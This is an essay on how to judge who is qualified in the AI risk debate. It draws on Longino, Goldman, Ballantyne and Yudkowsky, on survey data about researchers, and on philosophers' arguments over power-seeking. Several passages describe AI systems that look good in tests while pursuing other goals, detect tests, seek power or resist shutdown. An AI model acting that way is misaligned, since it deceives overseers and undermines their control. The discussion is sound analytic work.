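# Deciding who is qualified to take part in the debate on AI risk when no credential settles it

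## What has to be decided and what equal authority requires

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People with very different backgrounds disagree about how serious the danger is and what to do about it. AI risk has no standard degree, licence or course of training of its own, whereas medicine has licences and most academic subjects have at least a doctorate.

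Some participants in the debate are machine learning researchers, who build and study systems that learn from data. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best known of those who warn of catastrophe, and Yann LeCun is the best known of those who do not. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom wrote some of the early books and papers. Others taught themselves and developed their ideas on internet forums, mainly LessWrong, whose founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree. A few write under a persistent pseudonym, which hides their legal identity but stays the same for years, so readers can link their work and errors to one name. Many of these people lack a credential, meaning a formal and publicly checkable sign of competence such as a doctorate, a post or peer-reviewed papers. An uncredentialed expert is someone who has the knowledge or skill but not the credential.

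Suppose an unknown author argues on a forum that the usual safety tests may pass an AI system that later causes a catastrophe. The author reasons that companies train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks good to the trainers, so a capable enough system could learn to look good while pursuing something else. The forum's moderator must decide whether to leave the post up. An official convening an expert panel must decide whether to invite the author, or at least to put the argument before the panel. A reader who knows little about machine learning must decide whether to worry more.

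### A hearing, a reply and weight

All three might ask whether the author is qualified, but each would mean something different. It can mean that the author deserves a hearing, which is permission to speak where the discussion takes place. It can mean that the author deserves a reply, so that the people criticised owe an answer or a change of view. Or it can mean that the author's opinion has weight, so that others should move their own beliefs somewhat because the author holds it.

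A person can merit the right to speak, a reply, or trust in their judgment without meriting all three. A student who finds a gap in a famous proof deserves a reply, but nobody has to trust the student's claims about a related theorem. A forecaster who has been right about AI for ten years deserves weight even without explaining the reasoning, though this leaves others little to reply to. A critic who raises an objection for the fifth time after others have answered it may keep the right to speak but lose any claim on people's time.

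Miller and Pinto make a similar distinction in *Epistemic Equality*. Several philosophers hold that a community distributes credibility among its members. Miller and Pinto prefer to speak of participation in a discussion and influence over it, because people contribute data, questions and objections as well as testimony. An objection can oblige the person it addresses to defend a view, revise it, withdraw it or look for more evidence. Their example is a researcher who presents a paper, cannot answer serious criticism of it, and then presents the same paper to a different audience without mentioning the criticism. That is misconduct whether or not the critics had any standing in the field. By the same reasoning, the moderator and the official can decide what to do with the forum post before anyone has decided whether to believe its author.

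### Longino's four norms

The philosopher of science Helen Longino has argued that knowledge, and not only courtesy or fairness, requires a hearing and a reply. She starts from underdetermination, the thesis that no amount of data settles by itself which theory is correct. Longino explains in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) that a hypothesis always goes beyond the data and often differs from them in kind, as when the data are correlations and the hypothesis asserts a cause. Background assumptions have to connect the two. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, she gives the example of a hormone whose level correlates with some behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only for someone who assumes that hormones regulate such processes and are not by-products of them.

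The forum post depends on an assumption of this sort. A system's good behaviour in every test is evidence of good aims if we assume it would behave the same way outside the tests. Without that assumption, the same results also fit a system that recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. Two people can therefore agree on every result and still disagree about whether the system has good aims.

Such assumptions mostly go unspoken, so it takes people with other points of view to expose them. Criticism within a community catches the quirks of individuals but not what every member takes for granted. Longino adds that effective criticism may even entrench a shared assumption, because the assumption seems to have survived it. Her remedy is openness to critics both inside and outside the community. In her view, a community that discovers one of its assumptions is contingent must admit this and give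 up its excess confidence, but it need not abandon the assumption unless it clashes with agreed data or with the community's other values, goals or assumptions. The unknown author could therefore earn a reply and be right about the assumption, but only make the others less sure of it.

Longino sets four norms for a community whose agreement is to count as knowledge. In the 1996 version they are, in substance:

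1. Publicly recognised forums exist for criticism of evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. The community takes up criticism. Tolerating dissent is not enough; its beliefs must change over time in response. Uptake in this sense is what a community actually does with criticism, by answering it or by changing its views.
3. Public standards exist by which people evaluate theories and practices, and to which critics can appeal. The standards are themselves open to criticism.
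4. Members have equality of intellectual authority. Consensus comes from a critical dialogue that includes all relevant perspectives, and not from political or economic power or the exclusion of dissenters.

Public standards matter to a newcomer because they determine which criticism members must attend to. Members must attend to criticism that bears on the community's aims, but they owe no reply to an irrelevant post. Longino lets anyone apply the standards, including people outside the community who do not share all of them, so an objection can count even if the author of the post does not belong to the field. In *Taking Gender Seriously in Philosophy of Science*, Longino (1992) also calls the boundaries between communities porous and describes the difference between insider and outsider as partly a matter of rhetorical positioning.

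### From "qualified practitioners" to tempered equality

The wording of the fourth norm has changed more than once, and the changes concern the word "qualified". In Longino's book *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), a community was to share intellectual authority equally among qualified practitioners. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* still gives the norm in that form. The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected in 1995 that the added phrase weakens the norm, because it replaces equal respect for everyone on scientific matters with equal respect for the qualified, and Longino had not elaborated on who they were. Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, replies that critics misunderstand the norm, which is about reaching consensus through argument among all relevant perspectives, not through power or exclusion. This is a fair account of the norm's purpose,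 but it doesn't answer Goldman's objection, because a forum that admitted only people with doctorates could still claim to share authority equally among the qualified.

By 1992 Longino had dropped the phrase and called the norm simply "equality of intellectual authority". She argued that if a scientific community consists entirely or mainly of one sex, race or social class, that is prima facie evidence that it has failed to extend equality to all "potentially qualified members". The word "potentially" means that a community cannot excuse its composition by saying that outsiders lack qualifications if it never gave them the chance to acquire any.

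Longino's 1996 statement of the equality norm says that it is "meant to impose duties of inclusion", and that it does not give everyone equal authority on every matter regardless of their past record or training. In her 2002 book, *The Fate of Knowledge*, the norm became "tempered equality of intellectual authority". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Social Epistemology* explains "tempered" as an allowance for differences in intellectual capacity. Miller and Pinto quote a passage from the book saying that social position and economic power "ought not determine who or what perspectives are taken seriously". On their reading, capacity and relevant expertise may decide who takes part, but gender, race and wealth may not. They compare this to theories of justice in which each sphere of life has its own currency. Money can buy a larger house, but it should not buy more influence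 in an argument. In the debate on AI risk, a professor's training may therefore count, but the prestige of the professor's post and the market value of an AI company may not.

The two halves of Longino's 1996 statement fit together most easily if the duties of inclusion cover a hearing and a reply, and the allowance for record and training covers how much weight a person's views receive. Longino does not draw this distinction herself. On this reading, the moderator may not delete the post because its author is unknown, but the reader may give that author less credence than someone of proven ability. Longino does not say how to measure relevant ability.

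### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001) later took up that problem in *Experts* from the side of the person who has to choose. He imagines a novice faced with two supposed experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject that they trust enough to judge by. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, more than the vast majority of people have, and the skill to use them on new questions. He then separates a field's primary questions, which its researchers want answered, from secondary questions about what evidence and arguments exist and what prominent researchers make of them. Expertise in the strong sense covers both, but someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weaker sense. The distinction suits AI risk because many people know the arguments about catastrophe thoroughly, but nobody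 can yet check who is right about whether one will come.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence on which the novice might draw, without claiming that the list is complete.

The first evidence a novice can consider is the rivals' arguments. Many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. But the novice can still see whether one side keeps offering rebuttals that the other never answers, which is some evidence of greater expertise, though not conclusive. Quick and smooth answers are much weaker evidence, because people can be coached to give them.

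Another kind of evidence is agreement from other experts, and here Goldman shows why a head count can mislead. Let H be some claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The strength of their joint belief as evidence is a product of two ratios:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

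Suppose X would believe H with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so X's belief moves a novice who started at odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 1 to 2. If Y is just as reliable and reached the same view independently, Y's ratio is also 2 and the odds become even. But if Y repeats X's opinion eight times in ten whether or not H is true, Y's ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing, nor would the agreement of a thousand such followers. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that Goldman draws from this and holds that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is sound whenever Y's ratio is 1. It is harder to say how often this is true of real experts, and people who choose carefully whom to follow give the novice some evidence about their leader. In the AI debate,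 the worry applies equally to forum members who all learned from the same few essays and researchers who all trained in the same few laboratories.

Third parties may also appraise the experts themselves. Goldman counts credentials as this kind of appraisal and regards them as a form of agreement, because established authorities certify a trainee who has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. How much a credential is worth on a given question then depends on whether those fundamentals include that question. It also depends on who certified the certifiers, a regress that Miller and Pinto think is especially serious in subjects with little research behind them.

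Interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. In the AI debate, an employee who owns shares in an AI company has an obvious stake in the danger being dismissed, and a researcher whose grants depend on the danger being real has a stake in it being accepted. Goldman notes that a novice has much more trouble seeing a bias when the whole field shares it.

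Goldman thinks that the last kind, the track record, may be the best. A track record is a person's past claims or predictions, scored against what happened. It is useful because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can judge today. Few people can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right in advance, on questions with too many possible answers to get right by luck, must know something the novice doesn't. People who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others. But novices seldom have these records to hand, and no one will ever be able to score the most important forecasts about human extinction.

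The forum post's author has no visible credentials, no record, no known interests and no one who agrees yet. That leaves the reader with only the argument, which is the evidence the reader is least equipped to use. The moderator and the official may know the subject better. If so, they can judge the author's competence by their own opinions on the matter, which Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, calls direct calibration. Scientists ordinarily judge each other this way. But a moderator who rates newcomers by how far they agree with the forum will turn away people who do not share its assumptions, and those are the critics for whose sake Longino wanted the norm.

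## Judging people by their degrees in machine learning or philosophy

A moderator who does not want to rate newcomers by how much they agree with the forum can look at their degrees instead. The most relevant degrees in the debate on AI risk are doctorates in machine learning (or computer science more broadly) and in philosophy. But "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" contains several questions, and someone trained to answer one may know little about the others.

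### The questions inside AI risk

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a well-known version of the argument for catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets it out in six steps. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals. People will have strong incentives to build them. It will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems with wrong goals that still look attractive to use. Some systems with wrong goals will seek power over people. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

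To assess these steps, a person has to answer at least five questions, and the two doctorates prepare people for them very unevenly.

| Question | What a machine learning doctorate teaches | What a philosophy doctorate teaches |
|---|---|---|
| How do current systems behave? | How to run and interpret experiments on them | Little |
| How will capabilities grow? | The methods and their known limits, but not forecasting | Little |
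| Can people specify the goals they want a system to have? | How training shapes behaviour and how it goes wrong | How to analyse what people want and what counts as having a goal |
| What follows from arguments about agents? | Mathematical models of agents, in some specialisms | How to find hidden premises and steps that do not follow |
| How much would a catastrophe matter? | Nothing | Theories of value and of what we owe to future people |

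The question about goals requires training in both machine learning and philosophy. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Finding out when training has results like that takes knowledge of machine learning. It is easy to say what people wanted from an agent in a game, but what they want from a system with real influence is a hard question about human values.

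Some philosophers reject Carlsmith's final step because they hold that adding happy people to the world does not make it better. Experience with neural networks does not help anyone decide whether they are right. Neither a doctorate in machine learning nor one in philosophy covers the economics and politics relevant to companies' incentives or to how humanity might lose its power.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made across 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, those that do not depend on another disagreement. Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes (40 per cent) or forecasts (26 per cent). Claims about present facts made up 39 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent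 of the root disagreements, and values accounted for another 11 per cent.

These figures are rough, because one interviewer chose the guests and the language models had to infer unstated premises. They still count against relying on either degree. Machine learning is the best preparation for questions about how present systems behave, and philosophy for questions about value, but most of the disagreement is about what will happen, and by what mechanism, with systems more capable than any the speakers had worked with.

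### What a degree is good evidence of

A doctorate takes years of supervised work, and examiners have to accept the result, so someone who does not understand the subject will rarely get one. Lying about having one is risky, because anybody can check in minutes by looking for the thesis or writing to the university. Reading an applicant's work takes hours and requires a reader who understands it. This helps explain why officials like degrees. The European Union, for example, requires experts on its AI panel to have a "PhD or equivalent".

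The training behind a degree also matters. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning has usually built models, seen them fail unexpectedly, and had reviewers reject results that did not hold up. People who have only read essays about AI lack this contact with real systems. A philosopher has spent years presenting arguments to people whose job is to find flaws in them.

Goldman's account of credentials implies that a degree is better evidence of competence on some questions than on others. Suppose that six in ten people with machine learning doctorates can tell whether a safety test measures what its designers intended, but only one in twenty other people who write about AI can. A reader who knows nothing else about a writer should then think the writer twelve times as likely to be competent on that question if they have the degree. On the question of how bad human extinction would be,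 the two groups may be equally competent, in which case the degree is no evidence of competence.

### When people with the same degree disagree

Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun both have doctorates in computer science. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99 per cent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and LeCun's of less than 1 per cent. Whether or not a catastrophe happens, one of them will have given the actual outcome a chance of about 1 per cent or less. Koçak and colleagues compared what the two had said on a podcast and found that both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

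Many pairs of experts with similar backgrounds disagree about AI risk. Blake Richards works at Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, but unlike Bengio he thinks the attention to extinction does harm. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which he wrote with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Guillaume Lajoie, a mathematics professor, argues that this attention may keep people from dealing with the damage AI does to society today. Larger groups of experts are also divided. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated a range of AI risks. Their median ratings clustered around "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. They also disagreed more about risks such as misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, because there are no past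 cases to calibrate their estimates.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, and LeCun both have impeccable credentials, but if one of them is right about the danger, the other is badly wrong. People on internet forums have argued from this that credentials do not prevent such errors, and that readers should therefore judge people by what they say rather than by their degrees.

Others reply that degrees fail to settle disputes in every subject where experts disagree. People without degrees disagree too, so disagreement among experts doesn't show that those people know better. Few who argue against relying on degrees would consult someone without medical training about a serious illness.

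Both sides have a point because they are making different comparisons. A degree cannot help anyone choose between LeCun and Russell, who both have one, but it may help in choosing between either of them and a stranger. How much it helps depends on how often people with the degree are right about the question, and disagreement among them limits how often that can be. If they split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, and a reader who picks one at random will do no better than by tossing a coin. Their degrees are then evidence that they understand the systems they talk about, but not that their answer is correct. Medicine is different because doctors mostly agree about common illnesses and find out fairly soon whether the patient recovers.

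### What machine learning researchers know about AI safety

Critics of credentials also say that people can finish a doctorate in machine learning without studying the case for catastrophe. Field tested a similar claim by emailing a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, where Field carried out the survey. About one in ten people replied (111 in total). A year of relevant work or one published paper was enough to qualify, so the results describe people in the profession more than people with doctorates.

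Respondents said how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. One of the safety concepts, instrumental convergence, is the idea that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these make almost any goal easier to achieve. Another, scalable oversight, covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided.

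Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58 per cent said the same of scalable oversight. Among academics, the figures were 70 and 63 per cent. A third of all respondents were unfamiliar even with the alignment problem, the general problem of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests.

Field's abstract misdescribes a figure when it says that only 21 per cent "had heard of" instrumental convergence. According to the text of the paper, the 21 per cent are the people who chose one of the top two answers, that they knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16 per cent knew a little, and the remaining 63 per cent chose one of the bottom two answers. So 37 per cent knew at least something about the concept, and more than 21 per cent had heard of it.

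People may also have met an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43 per cent were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Most people who train models do this. And 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although far fewer knew that term well.

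Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The mean ratings for five of them are below, where "AGI" means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement, in short | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
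| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differ widely from the others on whether people overstate the risks, but much less on whether researchers should be concerned about them. Overall, 43 per cent agreed that the risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Many of the sceptics evidently think the danger is real but smaller than others claim.

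The safety researchers' averages rest on very few people. Field gives their share as 9.3 per cent and the academics' share as 66.3 per cent. No whole number of people out of 111 makes 66.3 per cent, but all the published shares fit if 86 people answered the question about their work, eight of them safety researchers. That group's nine mean ratings are all exact sevenths, which suggests that seven people rated the statements. If one of seven people moved from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the mean of 1.57 would rise to 2.14. Most of the group also came from one fellowship, whose members had chosen to work on AI safety. The gap between 1.57 and 3.27 is probably real because it is so wide, but its exact size is unreliable.

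Field found that people who knew more about AI safety concepts tended to worry more, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers (0.23 squared). The contrast was larger for scalable oversight. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, against 41 per cent of the rest.

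These figures cannot show whether learning the concepts makes people worry or whether people who already worry read about them. A job in AI safety would produce both the knowledge and the concern, and the sample includes safety researchers. Field also ran an experiment in which respondents read a short passage chosen at random, either one of three warnings about technology, including one by Russell, or a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the reading had an effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the experiment gives no support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone simply explained the arguments.

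Field's survey does support the narrower conclusion that a career in machine learning does not guarantee that someone has studied the arguments for or against catastrophe. The safety researchers, for their part, knew less than the others about the harder machine learning concepts.

### What philosophical training improves

A philosophy doctorate should help most with working out what follows from an argument and how much a catastrophe would matter. On the second question, philosophers often rely on their judgments about imaginary cases, and experimenters can test whether those judgments change with details that should make no difference.

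Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. In one of their cases, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme will save exactly 200 of them. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Among the philosophers, 32 per cent preferred the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79 per cent preferred it when the same outcomes were described by how many would die. Among people with degrees in other subjects, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

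The order of the cases mattered too. Respondents rated the morality of diverting a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five, and of pushing a man in front of it to save the five. The two actions got the same rating from 24 per cent of those who saw the diversion first and 45 per cent of those who saw it second. Philosophers were no less affected by the order than anyone else, including those who claimed expertise on these very cases. Asking people to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds before answering did not reduce the effect.

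One psychologist has suggested that the effect of wording may be rational, because people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, people's preference should stay the same when they see a second case, but it moves towards the middle.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021), a later study, is slightly more favorable to philosophers. It tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Only one was clearly significant among the philosophers, and it was again the effect of describing a choice between a sure thing and a gamble in terms of people saved or people dying. Laypeople were also swayed by whether a question mentioned the five swimmers an action would save from a shark or the fisherman it would kill. But the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant,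 and Wiegmann has acknowledged that the shark result would not be significant after correction for the number of tests.

Philosophers do better on other tasks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which they outperformed others on simple mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Nobody knows how much of this comes from the training and how much from who chooses to study philosophy, but that makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whom to listen to. A philosophy degree is decent evidence that its holder can find the weak step in an argument, but it gives little reason to put extra trust in their sense of how bad an outcome would be.

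### Philosophers for and against the argument

Thorstad's attack on the argument from power-seeking is an example of the skill. He separates three claims that people call instrumental convergence. The weakest is that power would help to achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for the weakest claim is therefore far from enough to establish the strongest.

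He then turns to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states that carry rewards, and shutdown is a state it can never leave. They prove that, of all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, at least as many favour moving to where more options remain as favour moving to where fewer do. An agent with randomly shuffled rewards will therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

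Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts what people infer from it. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. If they would, the danger has an easy solution. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is not much different from being switched off, then we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of states, and the original conclusion about shutdown loses its support too. Noticing that the theorem may not apply to real agents is closer to what philosophers practise than to the mathematics needed to check the proof.

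Other philosophers think the danger is serious. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four main ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Each has its own difficulty. A ban, for instance, needs the whole world to agree, while every country and company stands to gain from continuing the research.

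AI destroys humanity only if all four survival stories fail. If each had an even chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of destruction would be ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6 per cent. To push it below 1 per cent, each would need a more than 68 per cent chance of working. The chance of destruction is higher if the stories tend to fail together. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who rules out a significant risk is unreasonably confident in these stories.

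Their scheme is logically much like Carlsmith's, since saying that every step towards catastrophe must hold amounts to saying that every way of stopping it must fail. But a list encourages readers to doubt whatever is on it, whether steps towards disaster or safeguards against it. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately listed safeguards, to put the burden of proof on the sceptics. The experiments on framing give little reason to think that philosophers are immune to such a change of wording.

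*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) falls between these positions. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because one cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the ones people worry about most.

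A doctorate in philosophy can't settle the disagreement between Thorstad and Cappelen, just as a doctorate in computer science can't settle the one between LeCun and Yampolskiy. But the philosophers' disagreement is easier for others to work on, because Thorstad has said exactly which inference he rejects.

### Trespassing where no field owns the question

Part of Thorstad's case depends on facts about AI systems. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as evidence that advanced systems need not misunderstand their instructions in the crude way that some warnings assume. The refusal is some evidence of understanding,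 but what a model says in a conversation may differ from what it would do with real power. Finding out how the two are related takes experiments that philosophers do not learn to run.

Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) is about experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack competence. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found it did not have the effects he claimed.

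Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions. An expert in the field has enough evidence to answer them reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Some questions are "hybridized": answering them takes evidence or skills from more than one field. What killed the dinosaurs is a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Whether a capable AI system would resist shutdown is also a hybridized question, because answering it takes both experiments on trained systems and arguments about agents.

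Experts who realise that they lack another field's evidence or skills have reason, on Ballantyne's account, to become less confident, unless they have a good defence. He considers three and thinks that trespassers can rarely use any of them:

- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is fair enough for astrology, but an outsider can seldom tell.
- One's own evidence already settles the matter. If so, it is strange that the debate continues.
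- One's skills carry over. Research on learning suggests that they often do not, especially between very different subjects. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure.

A machine learning professor might say that AI cannot want power because engineers designed it, and a philosopher might say that better training will remove bad goals. Each would need one of these defences.

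Not everyone accepts that trespassing is usually a mistake. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never explains who assigns a question to a field and ignores the benefits outsiders can bring. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that relevant skills and evidence excuse trespassers more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which they take to mean treating existing opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously.

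AI risk is a hard case for all of these views, because no established field covers the whole question. By Ballantyne's definition, the questions about AI risk form a field, whether or not any university has a department for it. But it is doubtful that anyone has enough evidence to answer the central question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe reliably. If nobody does, there are no experts on that question for others to trespass against, and nobody to whom Levy and Varley's trespasser could defer.

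The idea of trespassing still applies to the component questions. Machine learning researchers know more than philosophers about what happens when people train a model, and a philosopher who contradicts them without studying the evidence is trespassing. But everyone lacks something needed to answer the question as a whole, so under Ballantyne's principle everyone should be less confident, including professors of machine learning. The principle gives no reason to silence anyone, with or without a degree, because Ballantyne objects to confident opinions outside one's competence, not to investigating the questions. Trespassing reduces the weight a person's opinion should have, but it does not weaken their claim to a hearing and a reply.

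Experts can limit the damage by making conditional claims, which Ballantyne counts as staying inside one's field. A philosopher can say that if training tends to produce systems with goals of a certain kind, those systems will resist shutdown, and leave it to others to judge whether training does tend to produce them. Experts can also say where their expertise ends. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, reports a guideline from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken that experts should qualify what they say outside their field when listeners may take it for expert testimony. The guideline applies to a machine learning professor who gives an interviewer a probability of human extinction.

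Ballantyne also suggests never trespassing alone. A colleague from the other field can test an answer, and if it sounds right to them, it becomes more reasonable to believe. The forum post's unknown author could do the same by asking a machine learning researcher to check the claim about how companies train their systems. Ballantyne admits that someone who needs help from another field is badly placed to tell whether the colleague represents it well, which is Goldman's problem of the novice and the two experts again.

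## Judging the argument instead of the person

A novice who could judge whether the forum post's reasoning was sound would not need to know who wrote the post or who agreed with it. Yudkowsky defends a version of this idea in the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007).

### How an argument can make authority irrelevant

Yudkowsky imagines a man named Arthur who hears two surprising claims about rocks, one from Barry, a famous geologist, and the other from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Neither gives any reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90 per cent likely to be true and Charles's 10 per cent. He then hears two surprising claims about physics, this time with arguments. David explains his in detail and gives references. Ernie's explanation requires several leaps of faith, though he insists that it is the best he could give to anyone. Arthur thinks David's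 claim is 90 per cent likely to be true and Ernie's 10 per cent.

The numbers are the same, but further information changes them differently. If Barry and Charles then make equally good technical cases, and the references check out, Barry keeps a slight advantage at best. If Arthur learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials, David is still far ahead. Someone who knows only the speaker's authority therefore still has reason to hear the argument, and once they fully know it, they have little left to learn from the authority.

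Yudkowsky explains the difference with a causal chain:

truth of the claim → quality of the argument → what the expert believes

True claims tend to have good arguments, and experts who meet good arguments tend to accept them. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that a good argument exists, which is evidence that the claim is true. But if Arthur already knows how good the argument is, the expert's belief tells him nothing more:

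P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

The vertical bar means "given". This relation is called screening off. Once one fact is known, a second gives no further information about a third. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery for 90 per cent of the time it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent, but someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, whether or not it is night.

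The equation holds only under two conditions. Arthur must know enough to follow every technical step, because otherwise the arguments are "just impressive noises". The argument must also contain everything the expert relied on. Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can completely avoid relying on authority. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a step may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He would trust E. T. Jaynes, a physicist known for his work on probability, slightly more than himself if both made the same statement about probability. But when he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, he went by the algebra rather than Jaynes's authority.

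### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much authority matters to a reader who judges arguments imperfectly. A claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. The argument for it has an 80% chance of being good if the claim is true and a 20% chance if the claim is false. An expert who studies the argument has a 90% chance of endorsing it if it is good and a 30% chance if it is bad.

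A reader who is certain that the argument is good should believe the claim with probability (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.8. The expert's verdict depends only on the quality of the argument, which this reader already knows, so it doesn't change the probability.

Most readers are less perceptive. Suppose good arguments seem good to a second reader with probability 0.7, bad ones seem good with probability 0.4, and this argument seems good. Good and bad arguments are equally common in the example, so the probability that this one is good is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.4), or 0.64. The reader's belief in the claim should then be 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.2, or 0.58.

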